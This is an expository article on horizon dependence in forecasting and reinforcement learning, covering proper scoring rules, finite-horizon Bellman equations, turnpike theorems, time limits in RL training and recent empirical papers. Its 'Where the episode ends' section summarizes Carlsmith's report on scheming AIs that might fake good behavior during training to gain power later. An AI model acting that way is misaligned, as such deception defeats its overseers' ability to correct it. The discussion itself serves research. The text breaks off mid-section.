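# Whether fixed-horizon training makes AI predictions depend on the time remaining

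## What it means for a prediction to depend on the time remaining

Many forecasting and decision-making systems learn or compete over a fixed number of steps, such as thirty daily forecasts, forty moves in a game or ten turns of a conversation. The total score over those steps determines how training adjusts the system or where it ranks. A system shows *horizon dependence* if its forecasts or actions change with the number of steps left, even when the question and the evidence stay the same. The subject draws on the statistics of forecasting, game theory and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error.

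Suppose a weather program forecasts the probability of rain each morning for thirty days. On day 20, it gives 30% and has ten more forecasts to make. On day 29, it gives 45% and has one more to make. The pressure readings, radar and recent weather match in every respect that bears on rain, so the weather doesn't explain the difference. Whether the scoring could explain it depends on how the daily scores combine, and the theory is fairly exact about this.

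The *horizon* is the number of steps over which someone trains or scores the system, here thirty. The *steps remaining*, written k, is the number of steps after the current one, so k = 10 on day 20 and k = 0 on the last day. An *episode* is one run of the task from start to end, over which rewards or losses add up. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for each situation, and stating a probability counts as an action.

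A policy that ignores k is *stationary*, meaning that "for every time step the decision rule is the same" (*Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons*, 2025). The same paper repeats a 1970 observation that a task that never ends, but in which later rewards count for less and less, is equivalent to one that stops at random. If the chance of stopping is the same at every step, the expected time left never changes, so a policy has no approaching end to respond to. With a fixed horizon, k falls by one at every step, and a system may be able to detect this.

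### Scores that reward honest probabilities

A *proper scoring rule* is a score for probability forecasts whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports its actual belief. It is strictly proper if no other report does as well. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the general idea back at least to 1952 and treat scores as rewards to maximize. The formulas below flip the sign and treat scores as losses to minimize, which *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) describes as the convention in most of the more recent literature.

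Let q be the stated probability of rain, and let y be 1 if it rains and 0 if it does not. The Brier score is the squared error (q − y)². For a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 30%, the expected Brier score is (q − 0.3)² + 0.21. The 0.21 comes from uncertainty about whether it will rain and is the same for every q, so the expected score is lowest only when q = 0.3.

The log score is minus the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened. Its expected value here is −0.3 log q − 0.7 log(1 − q), which is also lowest at q = 0.3.

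Some plausible-looking alternatives are improper. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) gives the absolute error, the distance between q and y, as an example. If a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 30%, its expected absolute error is 0.3 + 0.4q, which is lowest at q = 0, so it does best by reporting a 0% chance of rain.

### The baseline result

*Backward induction* means finding the best choice at the last step first, then at the step before it, and so on back to the start. We can apply this to a forecaster whose total loss is a sum of proper scores. Let h be everything the forecaster has seen so far, S the loss at one step, and V_k(h) the smallest total loss it can expect from now to the end when k steps remain.

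On the last day only one loss is left, so V_0(h) is the minimum over q of E[S(q, y) | h], the expected loss given h. Because S is proper, the minimum lies at q = P(y | h), the probability of rain given the evidence. On any earlier day the forecaster faces the present loss plus whatever the remaining days will cost:

V_k(h) = min over q of E[S(q, y) | h] + E[V_{k−1}(h, y) | h]

The second term does not contain q, because today's forecast affects neither the later scores nor the weather. Minimizing the total therefore means minimizing the present loss. The best forecast is P(y | h) whether k is 0, 10 or 10,000, and it is the only best forecast if the score is strictly proper. The program that moved from 30% to 45% on the same evidence was therefore wrong on at least one of the two days.

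The value V_k does depend on k. If the chance of rain is 30% every day and the forecaster knows it, the expected Brier loss is 0.21 per day, so the expected total from the present day to the end is 2.31 when ten days remain after the present one and 0.42 when one does. Many reinforcement-learning systems learn an estimate of this kind alongside their policy, so finding that such a system internally tracks the number of steps remaining is not evidence that its forecasts depend on that number.

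The result still holds if the scoring rule changes from step to step. Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Bayesian Model Selection Based on Proper Scoring Rules*, note that when a sequence is forecast one step at a time, the accumulated score is proper, and strictly proper if every part is, even when the form of the rule at one step depends on earlier outcomes. *Probabilistic Forecasting with Generative Networks via Scoring Rule Minimization* (2021) proves a version of the same theorem to justify training forecasting models on such a sum. The rule can't also depend on earlier forecasts, because if tomorrow's rule depended on what the forecaster reported today, q would reappear in the second term.

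Giving the steps unequal weights need not change the best prediction either. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) studies language-model agents, programs that work through a task by calling tools and observing the results. At each step, the agent reports the probability that it will eventually succeed. The paper scores the whole series of reports by a weighted sum of strictly proper scores. Its default weights fall steadily, so that in a ten-step task the first report counts ten times as much as the last. The paper proves that the best report at every step, even where the weight is small, is still the true probability of success given the history, provided that the evaluator sets the weights independently of the reports and makes all of them positive.

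The definition assumes that h includes whatever k reveals about y. For example, if the organizers of a forecasting contest tend to end it when the dry season starts, then knowing that one day is left is evidence about rain, and a good forecaster uses it. If a prediction changes because of this evidence, the change does not count as horizon dependence.

### Four ways the baseline can fail

The derivation assumes that the loss is a sum over steps, that forecasts do not affect later events, that the predicted quantity is defined independently of the end date, and that the forecaster has reached the optimum. Each assumption can fail, and each failure makes predictions depend on the steps remaining for a different reason.

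**The objective is not a sum.** Meteorologists often report a skill score, which is a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast divided by the improvement a perfect forecast would make. Gneiting and Raftery point out that this ratio is generally improper even when the score it is calculated from is proper.

A simple example shows the effect of k. The reference forecast is a 10% chance of rain every day, the true chance is 30% every day, independently, and the forecaster knows this. Under the Brier score, skill is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's total loss to the reference's total loss. The reference's loss is 0.81 on a wet day and only 0.01 on a dry day, so a run of dry days makes the denominator tiny, and the forecaster's errors on those days greatly reduce skill.

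The best report is 0.3a / (0.3a + 0.7b), where a is the expected value of 1 divided by the reference's final total if today is wet, and b is the same expected value if today is dry. This is about 0.5% if today's forecast is the only one, about 17% if ten more follow, and about 29% if fifty more follow. The forecaster's belief and evidence are the same in all three cases. The pattern fits a 1973 result by Murphy, which Gneiting and Raftery cite, that the gain from such hedging becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows. An improper score of this kind may therefore distort early forecasts very little in a long contest.

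The objective also stops being a sum of the losses on individual predictions when a forecaster is rewarded for beating rivals, or when it aims to keep its *regret* small in the worst case. Regret is the forecaster's total loss minus the total loss of the best rule in a comparison set, chosen in hindsight.

Researchers call a forecast *performative* if it changes the chance of the events it concerns. For example, a published forecast of a bank's failure can start a run on the bank. When today's forecast affects the situation the forecaster will face tomorrow, the second term of the equation contains q, and the forecaster has to weigh accuracy now against making it easier to score well later.

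This trade-off is easy to calculate for the Brier score. Moving the report a distance d from the honest probability adds d² to that day's expected loss. If the move also makes every later day more predictable and reduces the loss on each by g, it lowers the total expected loss when k × g is larger than d², where k is the number of days to come. A shift of ten percentage points adds 0.01, so if it reduces later losses by 0.002 a day, it lowers the total with ten days to come but raises it with one. On the last day, any shift raises the total because there are no later losses to reduce.

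A prediction's influence has to reach later steps for k to matter. If a forecast affects only the event it describes, its best value may differ from the naive one, but that value is the same at every k. Unlike most forecasts, a move in a repeated game or a step that uses up fuel nearly always changes what comes next, so some dependence on the steps remaining is normal for acting agents.

**The end date is part of what is being forecast.** The probability that an agent will finish before its budget runs out is different with ten steps left than with one, for reasons unrelated to incentives. A forecast of what a person will believe after a fixed number of arguments also depends on how many arguments remain, because it is about the person's belief after the last one. The best forecast in these cases is still the conditional probability, but that probability depends on k.

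The end date can become part of the question unintentionally. Raghu and colleagues examine runs that a step budget cuts off before the outcome is known. These runs are commonly counted as failures, which they show gives a forecaster an incentive to report the chance of success *before the cutoff* instead of the chance of eventual success. Suppose an agent has a 15% chance of completing its task at each step and can never fail outright. Its chance of eventual success is always 100%, but its chance of success before the cutoff is about 80% with ten steps left and 15% with one step left. An analyst who reads the reports as forecasts of eventual success will see confidence collapse near the end of the budget, even though the reports are correct forecasts of success before the cutoff.

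A trained system only approximates the optimum that the baseline describes. The time remaining can affect its output only if the system has some information about it. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) makes this point about agents with deadlines. Without time information, an agent can't distinguish situations that differ only in the time remaining, so the paper proposes supplying the remaining time as an input or giving the agent a way to infer it.

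Systems that read text often have information about their position already, from the number of earlier turns, the length of the transcript, a date or a stated budget. If late questions in the training data resolved "yes" more often than early ones, a system can learn to raise its probabilities late, and keep doing so in settings where lateness is irrelevant. Limited capacity is another possible source. A system that cannot fit every step well will tend to fit the heavily weighted steps better, so weights that are harmless at the optimum may still make the late forecasts worse. Neither mechanism involves reasoning back from the end. Either could produce the jump from 30% to 45%, and the jump alone would not show whether the cause was one of these mechanisms or a badly designed score.

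### Dependence that the question calls for

Some change in a prediction is correct as its deadline approaches. Suppose that an event has a 2% chance of happening in any month, given that it has not happened yet. The chance that it happens within m months is 1 − 0.98^m, which is about 21% with twelve months left and about 6% with three. A forecaster that gave the same figure at both dates would lose accuracy by ignoring the time remaining. Statisticians call the 2% a constant hazard rate, and *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) describes the exponentially declining survival curve that results.

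Asking about a fixed length of time instead of a fixed end date can remove this effect. If the hazard stays constant and the event has not yet occurred, the answer to "Will it happen within the next three months?" is 6% in both January and October. If a system's answer to that question drifts as its own training or scoring period runs out, the deadline in the question cannot be the reason.

Horizon dependence is also different from the tendency of accuracy to improve as an event approaches. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) plotted the Brier scores of language models and prediction markets against the time left before each question resolved. Accuracy generally improved toward resolution for both, and the markets overtook the models in the final hours because they absorbed late news faster. Since the available evidence changed as the deadline approached, such a plot cannot separate the effect of new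 evidence from the effect of the time remaining. It also measures the time until the event, which need not match the number of steps left in a model's training run.

Forecasts of one fixed event have to satisfy a further condition. Write P_t for the probability that a forecaster gives to the event at step t. The *martingale property* is that a coherent forecaster's expected next probability equals its present one:

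E[P_{t+1} | h_t] = P_t

Today's probability is the average of the probabilities that tomorrow's possible evidence would lead to, weighted by how likely each outcome is. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, illustrate this with two fair coins and the event "both land heads". The probability starts at 25%. After the first toss it is either 50% or 0%, with equal chance, and the average of those is 25%. Individual forecasts can move a long way, but the forecaster cannot expect them to rise or fall on average.

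The probability in the hazard example falls from 21% to 6% only if the event does not occur in the first nine months. There is about a 16.6% chance that the event occurs in that time, which would raise the probability to 100%, and an 83.4% chance that it does not, which would lower the probability to 5.9%. The weighted average is 21.5%, the same as the initial forecast before rounding, so the expected change is zero.

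A program that reliably raised its probability of the same event by fifteen points in the last few steps, without any new information, would violate the property. Researchers have built tests for such violations, and *Martingale Score* (2025) applies one to the reasoning of language models. However, a violation alone isn't enough to identify its cause. Augenblick and Rabin connect departures from rational belief movement to several ordinary biases, such as neglecting prior information and overreacting to new signals, none of which requires a fixed horizon. The property also applies only to forecasts of the same event. Rain on day 20 and rain on day 29 are different events, so forecasts of daily rain may rise predictably as a wet season sets in without violating the property. Any test that follows a single event would therefore miss the weather program's jump.

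### Where the episode ends

The steps remaining are counted to the end of an episode, but it is not always obvious where a trained system's episode ends. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good behavior during training to gain power later, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The *intuitive episode* is a natural-seeming unit that the designers chose, such as one game of chess or one conversation with a user. The *incentivized episode* is the span of time over which training directly penalizes a system for ignoring the consequences of its actions.

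The incentivized episode can be no longer than the period over which consequences can affect the gradients, the numerical corrections that training applies to the system. If training runs from January 1 to July 1, no correction can reflect a consequence that takes more than six months to appear, so the episode can last at most six months, and it may be much shorter.

The two kinds of episode can differ. In one of Carlsmith's examples, an agent can each day either take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent, and the designers call each day an episode. As he understands it, agents trained with standard policy-gradient methods, which reinforce actions that earned reward within the episode, learn to take the single point. Q-learning, another common method, keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action. In experiments by Krueger and colleagues in 2020, Q-learning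 agents sometimes learned to give instead, at a rate of almost 90% under some settings. Carlsmith's explanation is that an agent that usually gives also tends to start its days with a gift from the day before, so the estimate for giving includes reward that an earlier choice produced. He calls his own grasp of the details "hazy", but the experimental result is enough to show that a day isn't necessarily an episode in both senses just because the designers call it one.

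A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one), but Carlsmith reports that the standard architecture also gives the model an incentive, in training, to spend some of its computation on tokens further ahead. An experimenter who treated each prediction as an episode of length one, with k = 0 at every token, would therefore measure the time remaining to the wrong endpoint.

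The span of time that a trained system comes to care about is a separate question. Carlsmith argues that training an agent to collect gold coins within ten-minute windows could produce the goal of collecting coins in those ten minutes, or the goal of collecting coins over all time. Both goals may earn the same reward in training, in which case the reward doesn't favor either one. Designers may also want the longer-term goal. Carlsmith describes rewarding a system now for behavior that its overseers expect to raise a company's profit years later, because waiting a year for every reward would take too long. He also suspects, with little confidence, that training on longer episodes makes goals that extend past the episode somewhat more likely.

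A system with a goal of that kind has no particular reason to change its behavior at the last step, and neither does a *myopic* system, which optimizes only the score of the present step. Either could be trained with a fixed horizon and show no horizon dependence. The length of the training episode therefore does not determine how a system will behave near the episode's end, even when the incentives are clear in theory. Carlsmith recommends first examining the details of the training process closely, and he also considers experiments important.

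## An agent with a deadline

An agent that acts usually changes its own later situation, unlike the forecaster in the baseline case. The value of its new position or options depends on how much time is left to use them.

Let s be the agent's *state*, meaning everything about its situation, apart from the time, that bears on what can happen next. Let r(s, a) be the reward for taking action a in that state, and P(s′ | s, a) the probability that the next state is s′. Write V_k(s) for the largest total reward the agent can expect from now to the end when k steps remain after the present one. On the last step, only the immediate reward counts:

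V_0(s) = max over a of r(s, a)

On any earlier step, the agent also has to consider where the action leads:

V_k(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V_{k−1}(s′) }, summing over s′

This is the finite-horizon Bellman equation. The action appears in both terms, whereas the second term of the forecaster's version didn't contain the forecast. The function V_{k−1} is also different for every k, so an action that leads to a large but delayed reward can be best when k is large and worthless when k is small.

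### Two goals in a corridor

Suppose an agent stands in a corridor. A goal two steps to its left gives a reward of 1, and a goal five steps to its right gives a reward of 3. Moving carries no penalty, and reaching either goal ends the episode. The agent has k + 1 moves left, including the current one.

With one move remaining, only the cells beside the goals have any value, 1 on the left and 3 on the right. Each additional move spreads these values one cell further from the goals. The left goal's value reaches the agent's starting cell with two moves remaining, and the right goal's value reaches it with five. From that cell, the agent should therefore go left with two, three or four moves remaining, and right with five or more. With only one, it can't reach either goal.

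If the agent cannot see the clock, and the number of moves left is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 10, always going right succeeds in six cases out of ten and earns 1.8 on average. Always going left succeeds in nine but earns only 0.9. An agent that can see the clock would go right in the six cases with enough moves to reach the far goal and left in the three where it can reach only the near one, earning 2.1 on average.

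The best agent without a clock goes right every time, so it shows no horizon dependence. Its choice still depends on the training horizon. If the number of moves left were uniform on 1 to 5, going right would earn 0.6 on average and going left 0.8, so the best agent without a clock would go left every time. Comparing agents from the two training schemes would therefore show that the horizon had changed their behavior, even though varying the time remaining would not change what either agent does.

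### How far from the end the effect reaches

At the corridor's starting cell, the best move is the same with five moves left as with five thousand. Shapiro (1968) proved a general version of this in *Turnpike Planning Horizons for a Markovian Decision Model*. If the horizon is long enough, an optimal first decision is also optimal for the same task with no end. The result applies to tasks with finitely many states and actions and a *discount factor*, a number γ between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. The name "turnpike" comes from an analogy with long car journeys, in which the driver takes the same highway for most of the trip, whatever the exact address, and turns off only near the end.

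*Turnpikes and Random Walk* (Piunovskiy, 2021) gives a short proof. In the endless version of the task, every wrong action is worth at least Δ less than the best action in the same state, for some fixed Δ > 0. A deadline k steps away changes the value of each state by at most the value of the rewards it cuts off, which discounting shrinks geometrically as k grows. Once that amount is below Δ/2, the deadline can't make a wrong action better than the best one. The *turnpike integer* is the smallest k beyond which the deadline no longer leads to a choice that would be wrong in the endless task.

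The proof also gives a rough estimate of how long before the deadline its effect can begin. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, the rewards beyond step k are worth at most γ^k / (1 − γ). With Δ = 0.1, this guarantees that the deadline has no effect while at least 51 steps remain if γ is 0.9, or at least 757 if γ is 0.99. These are worst-case bounds, and the corridor shows that the actual number can be much smaller. But 0.99 is a common setting, and many standard simulated-robot tasks last 1,000 steps, so theory alone can't rule out an effect during most of an episode in those tasks.

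The distance is also sensitive to the discount factor. *Uniform Turnpike Theorems for Finite Markov Decision Processes* shows that the turnpike integer is finite for any fixed discount factor but, in nearly all finite tasks, grows without limit near certain discount factors. This can happen when two actions come close to tying, because Δ then approaches zero and even a very distant deadline can affect which action is better.

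Without discounting, the deadline can affect even the first move. Suppose an agent must alternate between two rooms and earns 1 each time it enters room A. It chooses which room to enter first and gets a one-time bonus of 0.5 for starting with room B. In a 101-move episode, starting with A earns 51 and starting with B earns 50.5. In a 100-move episode, starting with A earns 50 and starting with B earns 50.5. The best first move depends on whether the number of moves is odd or even, however long the episode is. Piunovskiy proves an undiscounted turnpike theorem under an additional condition, but warns that if two decisions are equally good in the long run, either may be the wrong first move at some arbitrarily long horizons.

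### Discounting as random stopping

The equivalence between discounting and random stopping follows from a short calculation. Suppose that after every step the episode continues with probability γ. A reward t steps ahead arrives only if the episode continues t times in a row, which has probability γ^t, so the expected total without discounting equals the discounted total of the endless task. Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, write the distribution of the final step T as

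Pr(T = t) = (1 − γ)γ^t

On average, γ / (1 − γ) more steps follow the present one. For γ = 0.99 that is 99 steps, and it is still 99 after the agent has already taken 10,000. The Bellman equation becomes

V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) }

The same function V now appears on both sides of the equation, without k, so a policy that depends only on the state can be optimal. In the corridor, going right is best when 3γ⁴ is greater than γ, that is, when γ is above about 0.69. Whichever goal is better at the start stays better throughout the episode.

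Randomizing episode lengths prevents deadline effects only if the chance of stopping is the same on every move. *Markov decision processes with random horizon* (1996) shows that for random horizons in general, an optimal stationary policy may not exist. If the length of the corridor task is uniform on 1 to 10, the chance that the present move is the last rises from 10% on the first move to 100% on the tenth. An agent that is back at the start after six moves has at most four remaining and should go left, even if it hasn't been given a clock.

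### Agents trained with and without a clock

Control theorists had long worked with the idea that the best action depends on the time remaining. In 2017, *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, by Fabio Pardo and colleagues at Imperial College London, brought it to the attention of reinforcement-learning researchers. The paper distinguishes tasks that really end from tasks that have a time limit only to make training convenient. That distinction has lasted, although the paper's algorithms and simulated robots are now old.

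To study tasks that really end, Pardo and colleagues begin with a game in which an agent can stay put for no reward or jump into a trap. The jump earns 1, and every later step in the trap gives −1. In a ten-step episode, jumping on the first step gives a total of −8, and jumping on the last gives 1. An agent with a clock can learn to wait nine steps and then jump, but without one its best policy is never to jump.

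In their "Queue of Cars" task, a car starts nine slots from an exit. On each move the agent can stay in the queue, which has a 50% chance of advancing the car, or overtake, which has an 80% chance of advancing it but a 10% chance of a collision that ends the episode. The agent earns a reward only for reaching the exit.

An agent driving a car one slot from the exit should wait with two moves left and overtake with one, although the road is the same. On the last move, overtaking gives an 80% chance of success and waiting gives 50%. With two moves left, waiting gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 90%, while overtaking gives 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 88%, assuming that the other 10% of overtaking attempts leave the car where it is.

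Pardo and colleagues trained agents on this task with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method. The agents that received the remaining time as an input learned to adjust their probability of overtaking at each position to the time left, a result Pardo and colleagues describe as optimal. Agents without this input learned worse mixtures of waiting and overtaking, which varied with the random seed. Comparing the time-aware agents' behavior at the same position with different amounts of time left directly shows horizon dependence in a trained system.

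The paper then compared the two kinds of agent on 19 simulated-robot tasks, nearly all with episodes of 1,000 steps, using ten random seeds for each task. Agents with a clock learned better and more stably on many of the tasks. With a discount factor of 0.99, agents without a clock often kept pace at first and then stopped improving. As they became more skilled, they reached the time limit more often, and nearly identical states then led to very different total rewards. Without discounting, this problem was worse, and training often broke down.

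One of the robots, Hopper, has a single leg and earns reward for moving forward. In 300-step episodes, the agent with a clock learned to hop along efficiently and then throw itself forward just before the limit, which Pardo and colleagues call a "photo finish". The jump gains a little distance, and the episode is over before the robot falls. The agent without a clock, trained on episodes of the same length, didn't learn to do this. Fixed-horizon training was therefore not enough to produce the jump, and the agent also needed information about the time.

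An agent may be able to tell how much time remains without an explicit clock. Pardo and colleagues note that agents without one often do fairly well. One possible reason they give is that something the agent observes, such as the distance it has covered, increases with time. Others are that time limits are so long that agents rarely reach them, and that the discount factor is small enough to hide the problem.

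Training an agent without a clock can also cause errors when the finished agent wouldn't need one. In another experiment, an agent on a small grid could earn a reward of 50 at one corner or 20 at the opposite one, with a penalty of 1 for each move, and every episode ended after three steps. An agent with a clock learned to walk to the closest goal if it could arrive in time and otherwise to stand still. An agent without one always set off, even when both goals were out of reach. It could have chosen correctly just by learning which starting cells were within three steps of a goal, but the learning algorithm mixed up early and late visits to the same cell.

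### Time limits that exist only in training

Engineers often cut episodes short simply to restart the agent somewhere new and give it more varied experience. A walking robot may have to walk for hours after training, even if no training episode lasted more than a few seconds. In such cases, the effect of the cutoff depends on a detail of the learning rule.

Many reinforcement-learning algorithms *bootstrap*, which means that they estimate the value of a state from the reward just received plus the estimated value of the next state:

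target = r + γV(s′)

If the robot falls and the task ends, no more reward can follow, so the target is r alone. If the program also uses r alone when the time limit expires, it trains the agent as though no more reward could follow then either. Pardo and colleagues propose keeping the term γV(s′) at time limits and dropping it only when the task really ends. They call this *partial-episode bootstrapping*.

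On the grid with two goals, this change alone made the agent head for the goal worth 50 from everywhere, which is the best policy when time is unlimited. Hopper agents trained this way on episodes of a few hundred steps (the paper gives 200 in one place and 300 in another) learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours of simulated time. On Hopper and a two-legged walker, agents trained this way did much better than standard agents, including those trained on 1,000-step episodes. In another task, agents had to push a cube to a series of targets. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually just enough to reach one target, but in 1,000-step tests the agents reached many more targets than standard agents did.

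The paper also repeated an earlier experiment in which learning became much worse as the agent stored more past experience for reuse. With partial-episode bootstrapping, the amount stored had almost no effect. Handling a time limit wrongly makes old experience misleading, because changes in the agent's behavior change how often a state comes just before a timeout.

The most popular toolkit for such tasks later built the distinction into its interface. Versions of Gym before 0.26 signaled the end of an episode with a single value called "done". Gym 0.26 and all versions of its successor, Gymnasium, report separately whether an episode *terminated*, because the task was over, or was *truncated*, because something outside the task cut it off. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, which explains the change and cites Pardo and colleagues, reports that on July 21, 2022,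 only one of the top four search results for "DQN tutorial" (DQN is a form of Q-learning that uses a neural network) handled the difference correctly. An agent trained with older code may therefore have learned from a deadline its designers never intended.

Reaching a time limit that is part of the task counts as termination under this convention. For such tasks, the Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* tells users to include some representation of the remaining time in the agent's observations.

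*Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) describes artificial time limits as a source of bias in value estimates. It addresses this by letting episodes run past the official limit until discounting has made the missing rewards negligible, using the same bound as the turnpike calculation above. With rewards of at most 1 per step and γ = 0.99, an episode would have to run 459 extra steps to reduce the possible error to 1.

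### Learning a separate value for every horizon

Another approach is to learn the functions V_0, V_1, V_2 and so on directly. De Asis, Chan and colleagues (2019), in *Fixed-Horizon Temporal Difference Methods for Stable Reinforcement Learning*, count the number of rewards still to come, h, which equals k + 1. Their method keeps a separate estimate V^h for each h up to some maximum H. After each step from state s to state s′ with reward r, it moves every estimate a small distance toward its own target:

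V^h(s) ← V^h(s) + α[r + γV^{h−1}(s′) − V^h(s)]

Here α is the size of the adjustment and V^0 is zero everywhere. The estimate for one reward depends on no other estimate, so it settles first. The estimate for two rewards depends only on the first and can settle next, and so on. This is backward induction using sampled experience instead of a known model of the world.

The method is mainly meant to keep learning stable. Ordinary methods estimate a value function partly from itself, and under some conditions the errors feed back and grow without limit. In this method no estimate depends on itself, so errors can't feed back this way, but it requires H updates per step instead of one. It can skip intermediate horizons when it only predicts the rewards of a fixed policy. Choosing actions generally requires all of them, because the best action can depend on the horizon.

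The additional values also give more detailed predictions. For example, subtracting the expected total reward over nine steps from the expected total over ten gives the expected reward at the tenth step.

An agent that learns values for fixed horizons may or may not behave differently as an episode ends, depending on which estimate it uses. Its behavior depends on the time remaining if it uses V^h and lowers h by one at each step. If it always uses the estimate for the longest horizon, H, it looks the same distance ahead at every step, and its policy is stationary. In the corridor, an agent that always looked four moves ahead would go left however much time remained, and one that always looked five moves ahead would go right.

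A learner that looks a fixed distance ahead can make very bad choices. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nidadala and Guthi, 2026) describes a task in which a greedy action earns 1 at every step and triggers a large penalty just after the learner's window ends. A learner that optimizes the total inside the window chooses the greedy action every time, and its true return can be arbitrarily bad. Its behavior would still show no sign of an approaching deadline.

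### Episode length as a source of information about reward

Episodes of variable length create a different problem. The developers of imitation, an open-source library for learning from demonstrations and human feedback, warn against using them to test whether an algorithm can infer a task's reward.

In CartPole, a standard test, the agent balances a pole and the episode ends when the pole falls. In MountainCar, the episode ends when a car reaches the top of a hill. Suppose an algorithm has learned only that the reward per step is positive. An agent that maximizes this reward will try to make CartPole last as long as possible, which means balancing the pole. If the algorithm has learned only that the reward is negative, the agent will try to finish MountainCar quickly, which means driving up the hill. In both cases, knowing the sign of the reward is enough to solve the task.

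The library's documentation cites a 2021 result in which GAIL, an algorithm designed to learn from expert demonstrations, reached a third of expert performance without them. By default, the library stops with an error if a user tries to train GAIL or certain related algorithms on variable-length episodes. Its developers recommend fixed-length episodes for testing such algorithms.

Fixed-length episodes therefore remove one unwanted source of information but give agents a predictable end to respond to. Early stopping can also confound tests of horizon dependence. If failing episodes stop early, reaching step 500 is evidence that an episode is going well, and a predictor that raises its estimate for this reason is not showing horizon dependence.

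### What recently trained agents do

Two papers from 2026 compare trained policies with what the theory suggests, and the results differ. *The Time Value of Evolution* (Siper, Khalifa and Togelius, 2026) studies a search for computer programs that trade futures. A language model rewrites a trading program eight times, and at each step a trained controller chooses a small, medium or large change. The controller receives the program, its record so far and the fraction of the eight steps already used. Its reward is the undiscounted improvement in the best program found by the end.

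In theory, the controller's choices should depend on k, because a large change often makes a program worse at first and repairing it takes further steps. The trained controller tended to make large changes early and small ones late, but it also responded to the quality of the current program and to how long the search had gone without progress.

To separate these influences, Siper and colleagues fitted statistical models to the controller's choices. A model that used only time had an average log loss of 0.7465 on held-out data, and adding the program and the search's recent progress as inputs lowered this to 0.7350. The improvement is statistically very clear but small. Assigning equal probability to the three choices would give a log loss of about 1.10, although part of the time-only model's advantage over this may reflect how often the controller made each choice overall.

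The controller was far from optimal. In 720 held-out states, the experimenters forced each of the three choices and ran four continuations from each. The controller had favored the choice with the highest estimated value in 51.9% of states, compared with the 33.3% expected from random guessing.

The paper also varied how far ahead the training reward looked. Counting improvements over four steps instead of one clearly helped the controller find better programs. Eight steps did better still on average, but the difference between four and eight could be due to chance. These comparisons don't show how much of the shift from large to small changes came from the approaching end, because programs late in a search also differ from programs early in one. Isolating that part would require changing the controller's time input while keeping the program and its record the same.

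Training can also fail to produce the optimal policy for the horizon. Maass and Janzen (2026), in *Completion vs Optimality*, simulate a bricklayer's career of 49 yearly steps, ending at age 65. Hard work earns more now but causes damage that builds up and lowers earnings later. Under the optimal policy, computed by backward induction, the worker keeps effort low from the first year.

PPO's simulated careers ended too early for that trade-off to arise. A career ends early if the worker does too little of the main job over a five-year period, and this happened in every evaluation episode, at an average age of 27.8. Maass and Janzen then fixed the division of work between activities at the values from backward induction, so the agent had to learn only how hard to work. Every run now reached 65, but in eight of ten the agent learned to work at maximum effort in the first year and steadily reduce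 it afterward. On a scale where 1 means no deterioration, these runs ended at 0.52, compared with 0.79 for backward induction.

The length of training episodes made almost no difference to this pattern. Maass and Janzen trained agents with horizons of 13, 20, 30 and 49 years and tested all of them on the full career. The runs that showed the pattern followed nearly the same effort schedule whatever their training horizon, and ended within about 0.001 of one another. In the 49-year runs, agents settled on maximum effort for the first year of the career within about the first 1% of training. A career starts with no damage, so the immediate gain from working hard dominates the early updates. A second simulation, of a 20-season basketball career, had a smaller gap of 0.150, and only four of ten runs showed the same pattern. Three of the four training horizons gave nearly identical results, and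 the fourth differed somewhat.

The comparison favors backward induction, which had direct access to the level of damage, while the agent received only a signal that stays uninformative until damage is fairly advanced. The final condition score is also an imperfect substitute for total reward. One of the two bricklayer runs that avoided the usual pattern ended at 0.825, better than the backward-induction policy, after what the paper calls a "mid-training reward collapse". Both simulations also use the same underlying software. The size of the shortfall is therefore uncertain, but the learned schedule clearly differs from the calculated one, and longer training episodes did not remove the difference.

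## Forecasts scored against rivals or against the best rule in hindsight

Unlike an agent moving through a corridor, whose moves change its later situation, someone who forecasts coin tosses has no effect on later tosses. But if the objective compares the forecaster's whole record with something else, such as a rival's record or that of the best fixed rule in hindsight, the best forecast can still depend on how many tosses remain.

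### Guarding against the worst sequence

Suppose a forecaster states the probability of heads before each of n tosses and is scored by log loss (the log score). Clerico, Flynn and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Sequences for Generalized Linear Models via Regret Analysis*, call this kind of game sequential probability assignment. The forecaster is compared with every rule that assigns the same probability of heads, θ, to each toss. Regret is the forecaster's total log loss minus that of the θ that fits the whole sequence best.

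Subtracting the loss of the best θ does not by itself make forecasts depend on k, because that loss depends only on the tosses. A forecaster that has a definite belief about the tosses and wants the lowest *expected* regret should still report that belief at every k, as in the baseline case. The dependence arises when the forecaster instead wants the lowest regret on the worst possible sequence, called *minimax* regret. It then needs no belief about the coin, but it has to guard against every way the game could end.

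The solution, due to Shtarkov (1987), is explicit. For each full sequence x, let L(x) be the highest probability that any θ gives it, and let S_n be the sum of L(x) over all sequences of length n. The *normalized maximum likelihood* forecaster, or NML, gives each sequence the probability

p(x) = L(x) / S_n

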